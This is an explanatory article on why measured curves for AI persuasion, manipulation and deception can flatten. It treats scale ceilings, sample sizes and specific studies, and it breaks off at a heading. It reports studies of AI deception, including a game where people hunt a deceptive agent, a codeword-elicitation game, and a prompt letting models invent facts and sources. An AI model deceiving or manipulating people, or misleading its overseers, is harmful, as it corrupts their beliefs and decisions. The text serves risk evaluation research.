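# When flat scaling curves for AI persuasion, manipulation and deception reflect human limits

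## What a persuasion or deception curve measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write and hold a conversation from very large amounts of text. Researchers have tested whether these models can change people's minds, and how much better each new model is at it. AI companies and governments follow the results because a system that could talk people out of their savings, or mislead the staff who supervise it, would be dangerous.

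On most tasks, larger and newer models outperform smaller and older ones. Researchers show this with a scaling curve, a plot of measured performance against model size, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or model generation. Some of the curves for persuasion and deception plateau, meaning that measured performance hardly rises for a stretch. The models may still be improving during a plateau, because the score also depends on the people they talk to and on how those people's reactions are recorded, and either can keep the score from rising.

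### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most work on AI treats persuasion as the broadest of these three terms. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define it as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist, which separates it from coercion. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on facts, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that damages the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that works by planting a false belief. A car dealer who shows a customer the service history is persuading rationally. If the dealer invents a rival buyer, he is deceiving the customer, and if he makes the customer feel guilty for taking up his time, he is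 manipulating the customer without lying.

Other writers define these terms differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a broader definition that includes deception, relationship-building and the hijacking of attention. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. One influential account defines it as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are hard to miss. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

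*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports that definitions of deception broadly agree that a deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, but whether language models have intentions or beliefs is disputed. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, therefore define deception by its effect, a false belief in another person. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true answers but selectively produces misleading ones when instructions or rewards favour doing so.

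An ordinary persuasion experiment measures how far opinions moved but not how the model moved them. Jones and Bergen expect a model instructed to change someone's mind to mix honest and manipulative tactics, and they see no clear line between the two in cases such as the selective use of true facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed. A flat persuasion curve is therefore compatible with models becoming either more or less manipulative.

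### The standard experiment

The usual test is a randomised experiment with paid volunteers from an online platform. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a typical design. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned the participant at random either to a text conversation with a persuader, who argued for the statement, or to a control group, whose members chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statement again. The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups:

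persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuasion group finishes at 57 and the control group at 47. The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Opinions drift like this because people reconsider when they answer a question twice, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. Subtracting the control group's change removes this drift from the estimate.

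An effect of 10 pp is an average: everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of the group by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. Simon likens a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

Studies vary this design in ways that change what the measured effect means. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, asked for a rating only once, after the message, which works because random assignment makes the starting opinions of large groups equal on average. Their control group read nothing. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Studies also measure different outcomes, so a change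 of 10 percentage points does not mean the same thing in each. A table of experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses percentage points for shifts in political agreement, changes in belief about trivia answers, and a rise in the error rate of people whom an AI system was sabotaging.

Some deception experiments also measure a change in belief, using questions with known answers. Others measure detection by asking people to judge whether a message is true or which speaker is lying. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes the usual scores, which are accuracy on truths, accuracy on lies, and truth bias, the tendency to judge a message true whether or not it is. In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which a player questions two AI agents to find the deceptive one, players were right in 56.6% of judgements over 415 sessions, compared with about 50% for guessing. A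 better deceiver lowers detection accuracy, so a plateau on a curve of detection accuracy is a stretch where it stops falling.

### From one number to a curve

An experiment of this kind yields one average effect per model. To draw a scaling curve, researchers repeat it with many models, put the effect on the vertical axis and choose a measure of progress for the horizontal one.

The simplest measure of scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Hackenburg and colleagues used it in 2024 for models with 70 million to several hundred billion parameters. Commercial developers often keep this number secret, so the team assumed 300 billion for the two largest models and checked that other assumptions gave similar results.

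Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) plots its models by training compute, using outside estimates for the commercial ones.

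Release dates are public, but plotting results against them combines the effects of everything that changed between one model and the next. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, plots many capabilities over time with a line through the best result so far. This line cannot fall, and a flat stretch means only that no newer model beat the record.

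How flat a curve looks depends partly on the axis. Model size and compute vary so widely that researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a tenfold increase. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. That trend is a straight upward line on a logarithmic axis, but it seems to level off on an ordinary one, because each gain of 1.59 points requires ten times as much added compute as the one before.

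Models also differ in ways that size and compute don't measure, most importantly in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 pp in the 2025 experiments, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Differences in post-training among the commercial models on a plot can add enough scatter to hide a slope.

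### From ability to plotted point

A model with more persuasive ability than another will appear higher on the plot only if the difference persists through every later step: elicitation, message, medium, person, response scale and average.

Ability is what the model could do at its best. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they draw it out with prompting, tools and training, which is called elicitation. Changing the prompt changed the result in the 2025 experiments, where a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an average effect of 8.34 pp and an instruction to argue with facts and evidence produced 10.60 pp. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

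The experiment then restricts the message the model produces. Many studies ask for a static message of about 200 words, which a person reads but cannot answer. In 2024 Hackenburg and colleagues thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that a text of that length could not bring out. The medium adds a further restriction, because a model cannot use its skill at answering objections when the reader cannot raise any, or its skill at building trust over months in a ten-minute chat.

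The result then depends on how closely the person reads and how strongly they hold the opinion. The topic matters too, because some opinions are easier to change than others. The person must then report any change on the response scale. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can report a rise of only 5 points, however good the argument. The distance from the starting answer to the end of the scale is that person's headroom, and experimenters try to preserve it by choosing issues on which opinion starts near the middle.

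The last step averages the answers over people and topics, and that average is subject to chance. Suppose individual ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average and 1,000 people talk to each of two models. The margin of error on the difference between the models is then roughly 2.2 pp either way, which is larger than the 1.59 pp gain expected from a tenfold increase in compute. Researchers can narrow the margin by adjusting for starting opinions or recruiting more people, but a small study can easily produce a flat curve even when the true effect rises with compute.

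### Three kinds of limit

A plateau is a model limit when it exists because the models themselves are no better at the task. The cause is then in the first link of the chain. It is like a sprinter's times no longer falling, even on a good track with an accurate clock.

A persuasion curve can go flat because of a receiver limit, meaning that the people in the test cannot or will not be moved further, even though the models may differ in skill. In deception tests, once people do no better than guessing at spotting an AI system's lies, a more skilful liar cannot make them do noticeably worse, so the detection curve goes flat.

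A format limit means that the test's medium, length, duration or outcome scale prevents it from showing a difference. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 120 kilograms gives the same reading for a man who weighs 125 kilograms and one who weighs 150.

Weak elicitation can also flatten a curve. If a poor prompt draws the same routine performance from two models, the result looks like a model limit, even though the better model could have done more. The causes can also combine, as when a short message hides part of the difference between models and stubborn readers hide the rest.

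These limits all produce similar flat curves, but they support very different conclusions. Only a model limit suggests that the ability has stopped growing. Under a format limit, the ability may still be growing without the test detecting it, and a different test, or a real campaign without the test's restrictions, could reveal that growth all at once. This matters for interpreting the plateau that the 2024 experiment found for single written messages, and for any company or regulator that ties extra safeguards to a risk threshold, a set level of capability or harm.

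A receiver limit can be reassuring, because it would protect people even from much better persuaders. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues noted that influential theories of communication posit "hard psychological limits to human persuadability". But the reassurance depends on whether the limit holds outside the test, where people may be harder or easier to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found large shifts in a single session but little effect over eight weeks of everyday use. Linch stresses the opposite risk, that tests may understate what a model can do because experimenters follow practical and ethical rules that a real deceiver would ignore. People who resist ten minutes of open argument might not resist a persuader who lies to them.

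## How bounded scales compress differences between models

A series of models can improve by equal steps while their measured persuasive effects level off, because agreement on a 0–100 scale cannot rise above 100. Two models that differ clearly in skill can then score a fraction of a point apart, too little for most experiments to detect.

### Headroom

Suppose that each person has a hidden attitude, which can take any value, and that the response scale records it through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

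recorded agreement = 100 / (1 + e^(−hidden attitude))

A hidden attitude of 0 gives a recorded answer of 50. The curve is steepest there and flattens towards both ends, as it would if people used the last few points of a slider sparingly. In this example, one model raises everyone's hidden attitude by 0.5, and a better model raises it by 0.6.

| Starting answer | After a hidden shift of 0.5 | After a hidden shift of 0.6 | Gap between the models |
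|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 2.3 pp |
| 80 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 1.1 pp |
| 95 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 0.3 pp |

The better model has the same hidden advantage in every row, but its measured lead is only one-eighth as large among people who start at 95 as among people who start at 50. The logistic curve also compresses answers at the bottom of the scale. Someone who starts at 5 could rise 95 points, but a hidden shift of 0.5 moves them only to 8.

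In 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage was smaller among people who agreed more beforehand. It fell from 8.7 percentage points at the 25th percentile of prior agreement to 3.7 at the 75th. They caution that this difference "may partly reflect less room for change" among people who already agreed.

The share of the difference that limited headroom could explain depends on where those percentiles fall on the scale and how headroom affects persuasion. Suppose they fall at 25 and 75. If persuasion closes a fixed share of the distance to 100, an advantage of 8.7 pp at 25 shrinks to 2.9 pp at 75. Under the logistic curve, it shrinks to about 5 pp. The observed 3.7 pp lies between these figures, so on these assumptions limited headroom could account for most or all of the drop.

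Prior knowledge is another possible explanation. AI's advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, compared with 7.0 pp among those who knew less). People who already agree may have heard the arguments before, and a longer response scale would not make those arguments new.

Headroom also affects comparisons between AI systems. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to identify the combinations of model, prompt and training likely to persuade most. Across all participants, these combinations produced an effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average combination. Among participants who initially disagreed, the effects were 26.5 pp and 15.2 pp. The gap was therefore 6.5 pp in the whole sample and 11.3 pp among initial opponents, so an average over all participants hides part of the difference between systems.

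### Saturation

Headroom describes what happens to one person's answer. A similar formula describes how an average effect might approach a maximum as models improve:

effect = E_max × A / (A + K)

In the equation E = E_max × A / (A + K), E is the effect, A is the model's ability, E_max is the largest effect that people or the test allow, and K is the ability at which the effect reaches half of that maximum. If E_max is 15 percentage points (pp), a model with ability K has an effect of 7.5 pp. Doubling ability four times raises the effect to 10, 12, 13.3 and then 14.1 pp, so the first doubling adds 2.5 pp and the fourth adds only 0.8 pp. Someone who saw only the last three results could easily conclude that progress had stopped.

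The formula does not show where the maximum comes from. A maximum as low as 15 pp is unlikely to come from the end of the response scale, because people who start at an average of 45 could in principle rise by 55 points. It would more plausibly reflect a receiver limit (how far people will shift in one short conversation) or a format limit (how much a persuader can fit into that conversation).

### A logarithmic law has no ceiling

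Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount, however large the model already is:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(scale)

In their 2024 study of single written messages, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasion increased by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.3 units, so it adds 2.9 points, whether from 7 billion to 70 billion or from 70 billion to 700 billion. Like the 2025 compute trend, this one seems to level off only when the horizontal axis is linear.

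"Diminishing returns" means that each added parameter improves performance less than the one before. A ceiling is a level that performance cannot exceed at any scale. The 2024 study reports "sharply diminishing returns" and also suggests "an imminent ceiling", but its logarithmic fit supports only the diminishing returns. The study bases the ceiling on a separate analysis of what the larger models did better.

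A logarithmic law must eventually fail because no effect can exceed the maximum possible, but reaching that limit can require implausibly large amounts of compute. In the 2025 experiments, the effect grew by 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, raising an effect from 10 points to a maximum of 55 would take about 28 further tenfold increases.

A saturating curve with a much lower ceiling can look almost the same over the range researchers can test. In the table below, both curves start at 10 pp with today's compute and rise at the same initial rate, 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The saturating curve has a ceiling of 15 pp.

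| Compute relative to today | Logarithmic law | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 8.4 pp | 8.3 pp |
| 1 times | 10.0 pp | 10.0 pp |
| 10 times | 11.6 pp | 11.4 pp |
| 100 times | 13.2 pp | 12.6 pp |
| 1,000 times | 14.8 pp | 13.4 pp |
| 10,000 times | 16.4 pp | 14.0 pp |

The curves never differ by more than 0.15 pp over the hundredfold range in the first three rows. At 10,000 times today's compute, they differ by 2.4 pp, and the logarithmic curve has passed the saturating curve's upper limit.

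Hackenburg and colleagues looked for extra bending in both studies. In 2024 they added squared and cubed terms to the fit and found no evidence that these improved it. In 2025 they compared a straight line on a logarithmic axis with a flexible curve, which did not predict the results significantly better. These checks count against a sharp bend within the tested range, but they provide little evidence about a gentle one or about what happens beyond the largest model.

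Forecasts of general AI capability face the same difficulty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to AI progress and compares it with the exponential trend that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had fitted. The S-shaped curve predicts a plateau in the near future, but the paper acknowledges that its model has this plateau built in unless significant breakthroughs occur. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

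### How many people it takes to see one point

Chance can hide whatever difference survives this compression. Suppose two models really differ by 1 pp. The measured gap will vary from one experiment to the next, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. With n people per model, and with σ as the standard deviation of individual answers (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the average),

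standard error = σ × √(2/n)

The usual 5% test treats a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An experiment with 80% power passes that test four times out of five when the gap is real, which requires a true gap another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / gap)²

If σ, the spread that remains after researchers adjust for starting opinions, is 20 points, detecting a gap of 1 pp takes about 6,300 people for each model. The value of 20 is an assumption, but it is close to the σ of about 21 implied by the 2026 expert study, where a comparison between groups of 1,081 and 1,396 conversations had a margin of error of about 1.65 pp.

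Halving the gap between two models quadruples the sample needed to detect it. Detecting the 2.3 pp gap between the two models in the headroom example takes about 1,200 people per model. If everyone starts at 95 and the gap is 0.3 pp, it takes more than 70,000, although answers near the end of the scale also vary less, which would lower that number somewhat. Distinguishing the logarithmic law from the saturating curve using the gain from a single tenfold increase in compute would take about 300,000 people per model.

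Real experiments are much smaller. The 2026 study aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader, more than enough to detect the gaps of several points that it found. But with 1,000 people per model, an experiment would detect a true gap of 1 pp only about one time in five. The 2024 study had nearly 26,000 participants, but it divided them among 24 models, a human-written message and a control group. Each of the 14 smallest models had only about 350 readers, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of more than 4 pp between two of them.

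Fitting one line through many models makes better use of the data than comparing them in pairs. In the 2025 experiments, which had almost 77,000 participants, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute was 1.59 percentage points, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For the models that commercial developers had trained with their own methods, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This nearly flat estimate is therefore compatible with no gain and also with a gain of 1.59 points.

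### Partial remedies

Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues that left room on the scale for opinions to shift. The ten issues in their 2024 study came from an earlier experiment, which had found that people could be persuaded on them and that the average Democrat and the average Republican both held moderate views. For the 2025 study, they chose the first ten issues from opinion polls that showed moderate support.

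But a group can average 50 even if everyone in it holds an extreme view. If half start at 5 and half at 95, a hidden shift of 0.5 on the logistic curve raises the average by only about 2.5 points, compared with 12.2 if everyone starts at 50. Results from issues chosen because people are persuadable on them also may not carry over to questions on which people have made up their minds.

Researchers can also divide the change by the largest change the scale allows. Economists who study yes-or-no outcomes, such as voting for a party, often report a persuasion rate, the percentage of unconvinced people whom a message wins over. If everyone in the treated group receives the message, a rise in support from 40% to 52% is a rate of 20%, because support rose by 12 of a possible 60 points. A rise from 80% to 86% is a rate of 30%, even though the raw change is half as large. *Identifying the Effect of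 Persuasion* warns that the usual formula often overstates the true rate at which a message causes people to act.

#### Censored regression

Tobit regression deals with people who reach the end of the scale. It treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more". The model has two parts:

hidden answer = baseline + treatment effect + random error

recorded answer = hidden answer, cut off at the ends of the scale

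The software then finds the treatment effect that makes the recorded answers most probable. It treats an answer at the end of the scale as evidence only that the hidden answer lay at or beyond that end.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) used this method to investigate why two experiments had such different results. In both, participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after a policy failure, while a control group used the same system to write about something unrelated. Stories about a cyberattack on satellites raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations. Stories about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to research training raised support for science funding by only 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

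The ceiling seems to have made little difference to the result of the science experiment, even though more than a quarter of participants gave the highest possible answer to one of its two questions. That share was almost the same in both groups (27.6% and 27.4%), and Tobit and ordinary regression gave the same tiny effect of 0.02. In the satellite experiment, the stories raised the share giving the maximum answer on personal importance from 13.7% to 24.8%, and the estimated effect rose from 0.62 with ordinary regression to 0.72 with Tobit.

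Ashkinaze and colleagues concluded that ceiling effects did not explain the weak result for science funding. Their evidence suggests that people had more settled views on that subject. Among participants who answered open questions about the task, 13.7% showed signs of having made up their minds beforehand, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. The weak result, which at first looked like a format limit, was therefore probably a receiver limit.

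Tobit regression assumes that hidden answers continue past the end of the scale, that random errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, and that the treatment shifts hidden answers by the same amount wherever people start. It corrects only for answers at the very end of the scale. If people approach 100 cautiously and stop at 97, as on the logistic curve, the method treats 97 as their hidden answer and does not correct for the compression.

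#### Item response models

Item response models come from educational testing, where a score of 80% means different things on an easy exam and a hard one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies a common version to AI systems. The chance that a system answers a question correctly depends on the system's ability, on the question's difficulty, and on its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

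chance of success = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

A persuasion study could treat each issue as a test question and count a model as successful when it moves a person from opposition to support. A model that succeeded on hard issues would then get a higher ability estimate than one that succeeded equally often on easy ones. This assumes that a single ability drives success on every issue and that the issues keep the same order of difficulty for every model. A model that excels at moral arguments but fails at economic ones would violate both assumptions.

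The method needs issues of varied difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that two well-known AI benchmarks whose questions are nearly all alike in difficulty reveal little about which model is better, while a benchmark with more varied questions separates models well. Even varied questions stop helping once everyone answers all of them correctly. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) simulated test-takers who became steadily more able until a quarter of them had perfect scores. The correlation between estimated and true rank among the top fifth fell from about 0.54 to 0.28. A statistical model with a bounded ability scale did no better than a conventional one, because no statistical method can distinguish people who gave identical answers.

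Choi also explains why a hidden ability scale cannot, on its own, show that progress is steady. A stretched or squeezed scale fits the answers equally well if the questions are adjusted to match. In the saturation example, ability doubled each time only because of the scale used to measure it. On another scale, the same models' progress could appear to slow down. To claim that ability kept growing through a plateau, researchers need evidence beyond the flat scores, such as results on harder issues.

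The text that models produce is another source of evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether records of how models solved easy problems can predict their ability on hard ones, using only problems the models got right. Having a judge model compare these records in pairs cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from the saturated scores alone. But the method relied on earlier models whose ability the researchers already knew from harder problems, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked in a new way.

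## Single written messages: why the curve flattened

The best-known plateau in AI persuasion comes from the 2024 experiment on 24 models, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported in full in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They tested 22 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from five families and two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The open-weight models had been trained only to predict text, so the team trained each one to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples. Differences between these models therefore reflect their size and original training, not their developers' post-training.

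Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, including border restrictions, assisted suicide and the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. The prompts were plain requests for a persuasive argument. Of the 25,982 US adults who took part, about three-quarters read one AI message, 5% read a human-written message and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

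A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The human messages, one per issue, came from researchers who had found them persuasive in an earlier experiment. No model beat them by a statistically significant margin. Claude 3 Opus also did not significantly beat Qwen1.5-7B, although the team assumed Claude had 300 billion parameters, more than forty times Qwen's 7 billion. However, the groups of readers were so small that the study could have missed a gap of 3 points.

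### The predicted gain from a larger model

The journal version compares the logarithmic line with several other curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which on a logarithmic axis is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again as it nears a maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that maximum at roughly 12 percentage points. Extending the curve, they predicted that a model with 3 trillion parameters would outdo one with 300 billion by less than 1 point, and that one with 30 trillion would do so by 1.25 points. Extending the logarithmic line from their main analysis gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points instead. Under a power law, another common scaling curve, they estimated a gain of perhaps 5 points.

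So the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve, and the data only mildly favour the log-logistic curve, which flattens, over the logarithmic line. The log-logistic curve scores 9.4 points better on the AIC, a standard measure for comparing curves, which is a substantial margin by common rules of thumb. It scores 1.5 points better on the BIC, which penalises complicated curves more heavily. When the team left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the rest, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the line.

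Some of that small advantage may come from how the log-logistic curve fits the smallest models, rather than from flattening among the largest. The curve bends at both ends, and the lower bend fits very small models whose text was too garbled to persuade anyone. The evidence for the upper bend comes largely from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. If they have more than 300 billion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggest, the flattening is even sharper.

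Those two models were also the only ones post-trained by their developers, so both model size and post-training change at the top of the curve. Hackenburg and colleagues thought it unlikely that the developers' post-training had made the models less persuasive, because both complied fully with the requests. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, they had also found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Meta's instruction-following version of a Llama 2 model and their own versions, though a pilot of that size could miss a gap of about 3 points.

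### Task completion

To find out why larger models did better, the team scored the messages on length, readability, vocabulary variety, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, but a much cruder score called "task completion" did. It gives a message one point each for having mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on the issue, and arguing its assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and GPT-4, which agreed with them 96% of the time, scored the whole set.

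The team estimated that models averaging 2 points or less for task completion were not persuasive at all. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Larger models scored higher, and after the team adjusted for task completion, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the maximum score. If larger models were more persuasive only because they wrote coherent text on the right subject, even larger models could not improve any further in that way.

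Hackenburg and colleagues are careful about that "if" because they had not planned the analysis in advance and did not assign task completion at random. Task completion may only correlate with whatever made the larger models persuasive. The score also has a very low ceiling. A dull but competent paragraph and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3, so full marks are weak evidence of how well a model argues.

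### Three readings of the plateau

The task-completion result does not establish that the models had reached a limit. Size no longer predicted persuasion after the adjustment for coherence, which may suggest that larger models did not argue better. But the team did not score the quality of the arguments separately from their effect, so the study could not have detected arguments that were stronger but no more persuasive.

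Later models do differ in persuasive skill, at least in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that the newest models in the 24-model experiment date from 2024. In August 2025 they had four newer models argue in conversation that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of people in favour by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8, while a short video by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between the older Claude 3.5 and human persuasion. These results are evidence against the idea that models in general stopped improving, but they cannot show that a newer model would write a more persuasive 200-word text.

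The second reading is that the curve flattened because of a limit in the people receiving the messages. This fits the finding that the best models were about as persuasive as the human writers, even though they are very different kinds of author. It also fits the differences between issues. The effect was small and levelled off early on affirmative action, but it was much larger and flattened less on privatising veterans' healthcare. The models and instructions were the same, so the cause must lie in the issue, either in how settled people's views are or in how much there is to say that they have not already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the gains from model size might be similar across issues when measured relative to the average effect on each.

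The variation among messages is difficult to reconcile with a hard limit on how far readers can be persuaded. After allowing for model and issue, the persuasive effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 percentage points. If these effects follow a bell curve, the best of three messages would on average beat a typical one by about 2.9 points, as much as the gain from a tenfold increase in parameters. Some of this variation comes from small models that sometimes wrote incoherently. The rest suggests that a 200-word text can be more persuasive than the average one is, and that a model that could recognise its own best draft would score higher without being larger.

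That suggests the format was too limited to show what a strong model could do, since it required only a few coherent paragraphs for a reader the model knew nothing about. Relaxing the format has sometimes revealed more persuasive skill, but not always. The Decoder reported that in the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers did no better than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages.

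On this evidence, a model limit is the least likely of the three explanations. The experiment cannot show how much of the plateau comes from readers and how much from the format, because every participant who saw an argument saw exactly one short text. It does show that, among general-purpose models available in spring 2024, much larger models were only slightly more persuasive per message.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested general-purpose models and deliberately did not train any of them to persuade. They describe their estimate of about 12 points as a possible lower bound for models with such training. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that training for persuasion made a small open-source model as persuasive as much larger ones, or more so.

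### Claude generations in 2024

Two months before the preprint appeared, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study in which persuasiveness rose across model generations. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* compared five models from three generations. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims concerned subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. For comparison, three people wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author.

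Among both the small and the large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the one before. The difference between Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive model, and the human writers was not statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both place Claude 3 Opus at about the level of human writers, and a curve that rises to that level may flatten there. Anthropic's series ended at that point and included only two small models and three large ones. Like any comparison by generation, it also cannot separate the effect of size from that of other changes in training.

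The seven-point response scale was coarse. One point is a sixth of its length, or nearly 17 percentage points, about three times the average effect in the 24-model experiment. Most participants moved by one point or not at all, and Anthropic suggested that people may have stayed close to their first answer, which would limit the measured effect. Averaging over many people recovers some of the lost detail, but only three people read each argument.

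The researchers also had no ordinary control group. Instead, they showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's answers barely changed. That rules out careless answering as the main cause of the shifts. It is a weaker check on whether answers drift when people have no firm opinion. Any such drift would raise all the models' scores and leave their order much the same.

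Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt. Anthropic averaged its results over four prompts, and the most persuasive overall was the one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources. The 24-model experiment used plain prompts, so it may have understated how persuasive the models could be, even within 200 words.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

Another flat result comes from arguments on Reddit. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which has about 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the reply a "delta".

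OpenAI (2024) tested its models on old posts from the forum and described the method in the safety report for o1. The models wrote replies to the posts. Recruited evaluators saw a post with either a model's reply or a Reddit user's reply, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades. A model's percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply.

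GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the term "superhuman" for scores above the 95th. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test for o3-mini in January and reported the same range. The o-series models reason at length before they answer and had clearly overtaken GPT-4o on many technical tasks, but they scored about the same as GPT-4o on this test.

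A percentile of this kind saturates even if skill keeps growing. Suppose that human and model replies both vary in quality along bell curves of equal width, and that the model's average is d standard deviations higher. Then

percentile = 100 × Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An advantage of one standard deviation gives a percentile of 76, two give 92, three give 98 and four give 99.8. The first step adds 26 points and the fourth fewer than 2.

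Grading on a five-point scale can also cap a model's percentile below 100. If one in ten human replies earns a 5, the top grade, and ties don't count as wins, a model that always earns a 5 reaches only the 90th percentile. The percentile also doesn't reflect the margin of a win, so a 3 against a 2 counts as much as a 5 against a 1.

Other results in the same safety reports suggest that the models were not equally capable. In a game called MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. The o1 models succeeded about 20% more than GPT-4o, and a version of o3-mini without safety training succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI noted that success seemed to correlate with general intelligence. However, the target was GPT-4o, not a person, so these results don't show that the difference would affect people.

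### The Zurich experiment

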